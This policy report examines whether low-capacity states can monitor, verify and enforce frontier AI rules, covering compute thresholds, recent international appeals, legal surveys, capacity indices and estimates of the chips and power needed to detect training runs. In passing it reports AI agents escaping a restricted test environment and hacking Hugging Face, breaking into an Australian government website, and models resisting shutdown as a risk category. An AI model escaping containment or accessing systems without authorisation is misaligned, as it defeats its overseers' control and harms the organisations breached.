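# Can low-capacity states monitor or enforce frontier AI obligations?

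## What frontier AI rules ask of a government, and what low capacity means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models on large clusters of specialised chips and sell access to them worldwide. Since 2023, lawmakers have started to require such companies to publish safety plans, test their models for dangerous abilities and report serious accidents. Diplomats have also started to discuss agreements that would require states to give one another similar assurances. To enforce these rules, government officials have to learn who is training which models, judge whether a company's account of its model is true, and act if it is false.

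Most governments have few people who could monitor or enforce frontier AI obligations, little money to hire more, and no frontier developer on their territory. How much this matters is disputed.

One side fears that an agreement fails if its weakest member cannot check what happens within its borders. A developer could escape the rules by renting a data centre in a country with no inspectors, and everyone else would face the consequences. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 of a danger that "none can contain alone and that does not respect the borders we defend" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

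Others reply that few low-capacity states host anything worth inspecting. The largest computing clusters are in a handful of countries, so a treaty on AI training could work without inspectors in most of its member states.

The reply works well for chips but is much weaker for users, since almost every country has people who use these models and computers that the models can reach. In June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) built by the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government website, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September. Inspecting every data centre in Australia would have done little to help. So the answer depends on the duty in question and on what a government would need to carry it out.

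### Capacity for what?

In this report, a low-capacity state is one whose administration lacks the staff, money, information or legal reach to carry out a given task. The definition is tied to a task because a government can be good at collecting tax but very bad at testing software, and there is no reason to expect one ranking of states to hold for every duty.

Estonia has about 1.4 million people and no frontier developer, but it is not a low-capacity state for most of the tasks in question. This is partly because, as a member of the European Union, it leaves the supervision of the largest AI models to the European Commission. It also has one of the most digitised administrations in Europe.

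Like Estonia, Nigeria has no frontier developer, but it has more than 200 million people and a far lower income per head. Its large market would give it more leverage than Estonia would have alone to make a foreign company answer a letter. But to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Nigeria would need specialists whom wealthier governments also struggle to hire.

A government fighting a civil war may keep its seat at the UN, sign a treaty and name an official contact for it, but it cannot send an inspector to a building in territory it does not hold. Such a state probably has the lowest capacity for almost any task, though it is also an unlikely site for a very expensive data centre that needs steady power.

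Wealthy governments can also struggle to enforce these rules. The EU's AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that has enforced the EU AI Act on large models since August 2026, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The same reporting describes a gap in the office's legal powers that more staff would not have closed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act.

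A government can also have the capacity to monitor frontier AI but not the will. The United States has more of the relevant expertise than any other country, but its president wants no new AI-specific regulation. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government lacks will or capacity, because either can leave no record of monitoring. Training courses and equipment would help only if it lacks capacity.

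### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI agreements often run three activities together, and they need quite different resources.

Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about what regulated actors do. For example, a ministry might require every data-centre operator to send it a yearly list of its largest customers. The ministry would need a law that compels the reports, an address to receive them, and a few people to read them.

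Verification means checking whether a specific claim of compliance is true. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with slightly less computation than the legal limit. To verify this, an official needs evidence beyond the developer's own summary, such as data centre records or electricity use. For claims about what a model can do, the usual tool is a model audit, in which someone outside the company runs a structured test of the model or of the developer's safety practices. Some audits use only black-box access, meaning the auditor can give the model inputs and see its outputs, as any user can. Others need far more access, which only the developer or a government with power over the developer can grant.

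Enforcement means responding to a breach with a consequence the offender cannot ignore. A fine counts as enforcement if the company has revenue or property within the state's reach, or wants to keep doing business there. A company with no local office, no local assets and few local customers can largely ignore a fine.

A state can manage one of these and fail at another. It might receive accurate reports but have no way to punish a false one, or be able to block a product without being able to tell whether it is dangerous. The second case is perhaps more worrying, because a government that punishes without verifying will sometimes punish the wrong company.

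### Who owes what to whom

The duties themselves fall under three headings.

A host obligation is a state's duty concerning the chips, data centres or developers on its own territory. A company must comply with the rules of the government where it operates. That government is responsible to its own public for supervising the company, and also to other governments if it has joined an agreement on the subject. The worry that the weakest member will undermine such an agreement is mostly about host obligations.

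A market obligation is a duty that a state imposes on the developers of models used by its population, wherever the models were built. No other government needs to be involved. The difficulty is reaching developers abroad, which legislators can partly address at little cost by requiring a local representative. The EU AI Act requires developers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, and South Korea has a similar rule for large foreign AI companies. Officials can then write to the representative and, if necessary, summon them.

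A treaty obligation is a duty that a state owes to other states, such as passing a law, naming a responsible authority, sending reports or admitting inspectors. In a 2024 open letter, scientists proposed an international body to oversee such duties. Fortune (2024) reported that the body would make sure states adopt a minimum set of safety measures, "including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". Tripwires are warning signs, set in advance, that require a developer to stop or take precautions. Companies would register their models and make the disclosures, but each government would be accountable to the others for ensuring that they did. Nearly any functioning state could pass the necessary law, but many could not tell whether a registered model had hit a tripwire.

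One law can belong under two headings. California's law applies to developers in general, but it works largely as a host rule because several of the biggest are headquartered there. The EU AI Act works mainly as a market rule because most of the models it covers come from abroad.

### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers need a way to identify frontier models before anyone has tested them. Several go by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a compute threshold is the total above which legal duties apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, compares total training computation to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

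According to the article, regulators like the measure partly because developers can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it afterwards. Universities and small firms also stay below the threshold without having to prove anything, because they can't afford large training runs. This helps an understaffed government by reducing the number of models it has to consider.

The first such threshold came in an executive order by President Biden in October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. Three that are now in force look like this:

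| Law | Threshold | Supervisor | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

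The EU threshold is ten times lower than the other two, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not under California's law, SB 53. Above the EU threshold, a developer in the EU must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

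South Korea's fine would be negligible for any company able to train a model of that size. Any force the law has must come from something else, such as large companies' wish to stay on good terms with a government whose market and chip industry they need. A smaller state that copied the law would have the same fine without that leverage.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. The EU counts compute cumulatively, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer could therefore honestly report two different figures for the same model, and the official who receives one has to know what it covers.

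Fixed thresholds also become outdated. The article cites research that computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. On that trend, more models cross a fixed threshold each year, which adds to the regulator's workload. The article also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. That is four doublings in three years, so an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Many more countries could then host the training of a model with abilities that worry people today, although the frontier itself would have moved on. This is the best reason to doubt that "few weak states host anything worth checking" will stay true. The article recommends updating thresholds continually and using them as a filter that triggers closer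 scrutiny, which is the step that requires specialists.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass agreed levels of capability.

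In the second request, the signatories also want countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This could mean capacity-building, in which a state receives training, money, equipment or seconded experts so that it can carry out its duties. It could also mean reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in place of its own but still makes the decision. The two lead to very different budgets, and the call leaves the choice open.

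Counts of the signatory countries vary. The launch list has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland gave the same figure that day in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and listed France, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as absent. By 6 October, Uuk's count was Finland, Norway and 20 others, or 22 countries. The total may have risen because the appeal stayed open for endorsement, though it is also easy to mistake 22 leaders for 22 countries. If France is the twenty-second country, as some later reports say, it joined after 22 September.

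Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and South Africa were on the list from the first day, so it is not limited to rich states. But neither of the two countries that lead the field was on it, and a verification institution would have to do most of its work in those two countries.

### The Security Council meeting and the two largest powers

As president of the UN Security Council, France convened a meeting on AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

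The heads of three AI companies spoke alongside Bengio, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to addressing state capacity. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted common standards and fast incident reporting. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more concerned about the imbalance "between a few countries and the rest of the world", and recommended open-source tools to spread both ability and control.

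Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had rejected centralised international control before the same Council a year earlier, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, objecting to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the objection to the administration's AI Action Plan, which describes many international efforts as burdensome, at odds with American values and open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. The administration would rather set standards in practice,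 by getting other countries to adopt American technology. A government that did so without evaluators of its own would, in effect, be relying on the seller.

China publicly took the other side. The News International reported that its representative, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and said that AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity". China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But China can favour oversight in the Council, where it holds a veto, without accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres, and nothing it said there committed it to accepting them.

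Other members' views bear more directly on weak states. Russia's deputy representative wanted states to decide on controls at the national level (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Each government would then have to rely on whatever capacity it has. Liberia's representative, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, and warned against both too much and too little regulation.

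In late 2026, the strongest member's refusal to take part leaves a larger gap in any global scheme than the usual worry, an unwatched data centre in a poor country, because much of the frontier work takes place in the strongest member. One partial exception is a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions as a separate track from the UN's.

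### What binds anyone today

The duties with legal force in December 2026 fall almost entirely on companies. Developers above certain compute thresholds owe them to the European Commission, California and South Korea. China has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, but they do not depend on such thresholds. Few other states bind frontier developers specifically. The AI Act also requires EU member states to name national authorities, but the Commission handles the largest models on their behalf.

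No treaty in force obliges a state to inspect data centres for AI training, test frontier models or admit foreign inspectors to do either. The September call only proposes exploring a possible institution, and mandatory pre-release testing in the form the signatories want is still a request. Kenya or Moldova could endorse both without taking on any enforceable task.

The newest text is also voluntary. On 9 November 2026 Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, which seems right about enforcement. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to strict compliance with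 safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. That wording could still matter to governments with few specialists, because establishing a standard for frontier models takes a team of specialists, while recognising another country's takes a legal power and somebody able to tell a good standard from a bad one.

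## What legal surveys and capacity indices show about governments today

A government's laws are easier to study than its staff, because laws are public and researchers can read them from abroad. Most of the evidence on what governments can do about frontier AI today therefore comes from surveys of legal texts and from indices that score countries partly on the same texts.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

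In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union. They define "AI middle powers" as places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people sell, use or regulate frontier models. They set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, as California does. The sample includes France and Canada because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below that threshold.

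The team chose countries from a spread of regions and had to consider which languages its members could read, so the sample is not random. It also scored each country on measures such as economic weight and computing infrastructure, with scores ranging from 3.42 out of ten for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The World Bank classifies Kenya, Nigeria and India as lower-middle-income and the other countries as richer, so the sample includes no low-income country. The authors warn against generalising from it.

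Five researchers searched for and coded documents between 8 June and 30 July 2026, accepting only official texts. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI (a broader class than frontier AI) or one of its types, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models, such as a system that resists shutdown. They excluded defence and national security, where many rules are unpublished.

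In the 101 documents that passed, the researchers looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty, what kind of legal text contains it and what happens if someone ignores it. An AI model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

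The team also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a full search turned up nothing on a subject and an outside expert on the country could not point to a missing document. It gave searches that nobody could complete a different label, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody examined. South Africa, whose government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026, had no provisions on any of the four subjects. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. The 205 can't be a count of national gaps, because twenty jurisdictions and four subjects make only 80 combinations.

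Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that no parliament has passed. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own.

The number of documents a government publishes is a poor guide to its power over developers. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, more than almost any other government in the sample. Twelve are binding, but they are all in two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

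Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a second binding duty that applies to whoever built the model. Either way, at least eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. In 90 of the 136 provisions, self-assessment is the only option or one of several. Most texts that call for a safety test don't specify what would count as passing it. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

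Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the rest rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14% of them, about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor.

The lack of a named monitor is less alarming for some prohibitions than for others. Many absolute bans are in criminal law, which relies on complaints and ordinary policing. Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online can go to the police, even if the statute names no monitor. But nobody can complain about a model that could help build a biological weapon until someone has used it for that. The dataset contains only one prohibition on AI that helps people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

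### A reporting duty in four parts

Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report serious incidents into four parts: an addressee who receives the report, a trigger that makes it due, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that if any of these is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. European data protection law has all four. A company that suffers a data breach must tell a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

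The survey found 27 reporting provisions in AI rules, and only three state both a period and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts' use of generative AI.

South Korea makes a good test case, because it has gone further than any other country in the sample in binding developers by its own legislation. Yet its AI Basic Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty the team found is in guidelines for the financial sector:

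| Part | What the Korean guidelines provide |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The financial supervisor |
| Trigger | An AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen |
| Period | "Immediately", without a number of hours or days |
| Consequence | None, as the guidelines are voluntary |

Korea has two of the four parts, and the duty applies to financial companies. Under these guidelines, a developer in Seoul whose model escaped from a test environment would not have to report it to anyone. The trigger is better than most in one respect, because it includes incidents that have not happened yet. A draft notice under the AI Basic Act, out for consultation in the summer of 2026, may close part of the gap.

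Almost any government could write all four parts into law with a few pages of drafting. Reading the reports afterwards and working out which companies should have sent one and didn't takes much more work.

### Kenya, Nigeria and India

The sample's averages mix rich countries that chose light rules with poorer ones that may have had less choice. The three poorest countries in the sample look quite different from one another.

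Kenya has provisions on all four subjects but no binding law on any of them. Its national strategy commits the government to an incident-reporting channel that does not exist yet. A bill before parliament would impose duties on model providers, provide for accredited AI auditors and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. If it passes, Kenya will have stricter rules for developers than Japan or the United Kingdom. It would then need to staff the commissioner's office, but the survey did not look at budgets.

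The only relevant document found for Nigeria was a digital economy bill that was still in committee. It would require evaluation and risk assessment, and a regulator would accredit the auditors. It has no prohibition specific to general-purpose AI and no duty to report incidents.

India's nine documents contain twenty provisions, five of them on reporting, which is more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. But the deadline and the penalty that a good reporting duty needs are in separate documents. Guidance from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, sets a six-hour deadline without a penalty. Binding rules for online platforms carry a penalty, the loss of legal protection for what users post, but set no deadline for the report. India's AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. Under the government's guidelines, reports to a planned national incident database should carry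 no threat of punishment, so that companies will be more open. That seems reasonable for a database meant for learning, but it means no one can be forced to report to it.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted tougher bills than most of the richer countries in the sample. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether regulatory ambition falls as a country's AI industry grows, but their data are not enough to tell. These four countries' bills may be tougher because a government with no large developers has little to lose by drafting strict rules, or because no one has to pay to enforce a bill until it becomes law.

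### National authorities in the European Union

EU members should find regulating AI easier, since the EU writes the law and the Commission supervises the largest models. Each member state still has to name authorities for the rest of the AI Act, including its rules on AI in recruitment and the labelling of deepfakes.

Even naming authorities has been slow. The deadline was 2 August 2025. Germany's law on the AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026 and gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms and energy networks, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Germany has one of the best-resourced administrations in the world, yet it was almost a year late. If a treaty gave poorer states twelve months to name an authority, many would probably miss the deadline for reasons unrelated to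 technical skill.

Denmark was later still, at least in part. On 6 August 2026 it had yet to name a national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Danes had no obvious place to complain about an unlabelled deepfake. The article is about the rules on chatbots and deepfakes, so Denmark may well have had authorities for other parts of the Act.

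Ireland has a similar population and took a different route. In September 2025 its government named fifteen existing bodies, including the central bank and the data protection commission, and planned a central office to coordinate them. Each body already knows the companies in its field and has powers over them, but all fifteen now need someone who understands AI. If each hires one specialist, none of those specialists will have a colleague in the same office who can check their work. If the central office hires all fifteen, they can work as a team, but they will have to borrow the other bodies' powers whenever they want to act. For a country with only three or four specialists in its whole administration, putting them in a central office looks clearly better.

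A government can name an authority without hiring anyone, so even a full list of authorities would not show how many can monitor or enforce AI obligations. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel thinks the greater test for the EU's single market is now how national administrations enforce the rules.

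### What capacity indices measure

Legal surveys are slow, and few include the poorest countries. Indices cover many more countries but are less precise. Two of the best-known indices have recent editions.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a South African think tank, measures how far countries have turned commitments on human rights and AI into laws, institutions and programmes. Local experts in 135 countries gathered the evidence, which covers November 2023 to September 2025. The average score in the second edition is about 35 out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The published averages are by region, so there is no figure for low-income countries. The closest are 27 for the Global South and 22 for Africa, compared with 55 for the Global North.

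Where countries had a relevant framework, there was evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. In Africa, only 21% of 170 documented cases were legally enforceable, or about 36 cases across 39 countries.

The latest Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), ranks 195 governments by how well they can "harness AI to benefit the public". It uses 69 indicators in areas such as policy, data, computing infrastructure and online public services. Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest regional average, at 29.12 out of 100, followed by the Pacific at 31.05, even though Australia ranks ninth in the world. This index also gives no average by income group. Among low-income countries, Ethiopia and Rwanda made the top hundred, while Afghanistan has no AI strategy and lags behind its region.

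In UNESCO's readiness assessment, a country reviews its own laws, institutions and infrastructure with the help of experts, and gets a report with recommendations instead of a rank. The assessment is not fully independent of the first index, because the Global Center on AI Governance also led it in nine countries.

All three can help a ministry decide what to work on next, but they are poor guides to which states could enforce a rule against a frontier developer. South Africa ranks first in sub-Saharan Africa on the Oxford Insights index, yet it is the country where Schwab and colleagues found no relevant provision. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, Nigeria ranks first in Africa and 38th in the world on the Global Index, but in the legal survey it has one bill, which has not passed. Kyrgyzstan (51.64) scores higher on the Global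 Index than South Korea (47.69), although South Korea has binding duties for developers and a chip industry that those developers need.

These scores may all be accurate, but a country can protect children's rights well or run good public services without having any power over a company in California. A readiness score is therefore a poor basis for deciding which states could carry out a treaty.

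Governments can also earn points with documents, so a government could probably climb far up the rankings before it had hired anyone able to test a model. Egypt, the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia all got a perfect 100 for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Thirteen countries in sub-Saharan Africa promise in their strategies to monitor the risks of AI, but Iida and colleagues found a detailed method for assessing those risks in only four. The number of countries with a strategy is still growing, particularly among lower-income economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

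### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Surveys and indices mostly record what governments have written down or said about themselves. Schwab and colleagues say they recorded whether a body has legal powers, but not whether it has the staff or money to use them, and they did not observe whether companies file reports or officials act on them. None of these sources counts inspections or penalties. The implementation figures in the Global Index come closest, but implementation there can mean a budget, a programme or a consultation. In Africa, the Index's researchers found evidence of implementation for 66% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability, presumably because running a training course is easier than supervising a company.

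Legal surveys can also understate a government's influence over companies. The survey lists no binding law for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies treat a ministry's guidance as mandatory. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence, although the guidance is not formally law. In Chile, according to another interviewee, a recommendation from the consumer agency led commercial websites to have their chatbots identify themselves as AI.

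The Emirati guidance works because banks need a licence from the central bank. Many low-capacity states have a bank supervisor or telecoms regulator with similar power over local firms, even if they have no AI law. The legal surveys therefore probably underrate what these states can do about companies that use AI domestically. However, banks' reporting duties still depend on the kinds of incident that banking law covers, so a bank may not have to report a dangerous AI failure that causes no fraud, data breach or service outage. Foreign developers also usually need no licence from these regulators, so the regulators lack the same power over them.

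### Leicht's case for governing deployment

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that states without a frontier developer should govern how people deploy models and leave development alone. In essays that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Leicht argues that the EU AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers. Leicht also argues that international agreements cannot bind a United States government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that rules with effect abroad used to work partly because few people paid attention to them, which is no longer true of AI rules.

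Most of the AI legislation in the study's twenty jurisdictions already concerns public procurement, government offices, online platforms and banks. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 cover a use of AI and only 24 cover a system's capabilities. Schwab and colleagues would treat this focus on uses as a design in its own right, not as a failed attempt to govern models.

The same data give some support to Leicht. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on uses also specify a way to detect a breach, compared with two fifths of those on capabilities.

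The survey shows that governments have chosen to regulate deployment, but it has no evidence on whether this works. A model's dangerous abilities come from its training, and every product built on the model inherits them. A health ministry can forbid its hospitals to use a model that writes malware, but criminals can still use it. Schwab and colleagues therefore argue that duties on deployment cannot simply replace duties on development.

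Deployment is also more work to oversee than training, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while tens of thousands of organisations in a country the size of Kenya might use them. Leicht seems right that a low-capacity state has more legal power over the organisations using the models than over the companies training them. But a state with twenty inspectors could visit only a tiny share of those organisations in a year, and it would need a good way to choose which.

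## Calculating what it takes to check a compute threshold

Developers train frontier models at a few sites, which run thousands of chips for weeks and need heavy cooling and a large electricity supply. A ministry can estimate how many chips and how much electricity a training run at a given compute threshold would need, and then ask whether anyone in the country would notice that much being used.

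### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. One starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, or about six in total. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take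 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

This shortcut works for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so an official has to ask how many.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

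The hardware method is more useful for a government because only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, whereas chips have to cross a border, occupy a building and draw power. Officials should ask for both estimates when they can get them, because a large gap between the two needs explaining.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the threshold, without breaking the reporting rules. A careful official would ask questions about any figure above roughly 7.7 × 10^24.

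The legal figure also depends on which computation counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does training a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A site's total chip-hours include both counted and uncounted work, so they give an upper limit on the legal figure for any training done there. If that limit is below the threshold, the official can stop checking.

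### A worked example

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs its chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation. Each chip then performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Dividing 10^25 by this gives about 3,200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 4.5 megawatts (MW). A threshold of 10^26 takes ten times as many chips and ten times as much power.

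The H100 went on sale in 2022, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Its maker, NVIDIA, lists a 100 MW site with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips. That works out to 2.5 kilowatts and about 4 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip at 16 bits. Rubin chips can also train at 8 bits, which stores each number less precisely but makes them more than four times as fast. The European Commission counts operations the same at any precision, so a developer working at 8 bits reaches the threshold with far fewer chips.

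| Chip and precision | Chips for 10^25 | Power | Chips for 10^26 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 800 | 2 MW | 8,000 | 20 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 184 | 0.46 MW | 1,840 | 4.6 MW |

Every row of the table assumes 90 days and 40% utilisation, which is probably optimistic for 8-bit training. NVIDIA puts 72 Rubin chips in a rack, so on the bottom row's figures, three racks would be enough to reach the EU threshold in three months.

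Developers can also use fewer chips for longer, because the thresholds apply to total compute. About 800 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year on just over 1 MW of power. A ministry that looked only for clusters of 3,200 chips would miss this smaller cluster.

In a small country whose grid carries 200 MW on average, an H100 site able to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take more than a fifth of the load, and the national utility could hardly connect it without planning new supply. With Rubin chips at 16 bits, the share would fall to a tenth, which is still hard to overlook. The 4.5 MW site would take just over 2%, like a sizeable factory. The three racks would need about as much electricity as a large hotel, and nobody at the utility would find that unusual.

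### What a government can see cheaply

The electricity company is probably the best place to start, because a data centre's load is high and flat day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. This is a weak signal worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges have a similar profile, and cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. But a small country may have only a few dozen customers of any kind above 1 MW, and the utility already bills them, so a clerk could go through the list in a day. The clerk would miss a site that generates its own power or has taken over a closed factory's connection.

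Customs officers have a chance to see the chips arrive. The 3,200 H100s in the example would normally come in about 400 eight-chip servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research that used existing trade codes to track semiconductor shipments and identify transit countries. But import records miss smuggled and misdescribed goods, and they don't show where the servers went after clearing the port.

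Building permits can add an address and an owner. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large AI data centres around the world. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known Chinese or smaller owners, but they conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Permits are least useful where a company fits out an existing warehouse or where people often build without a permit.

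Satellite images need no cooperation from anyone on the ground, so a foreign government or an international body could supply them. They can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally found on much bigger buildings. A 1 MW data centre has coolers that look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data centre fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

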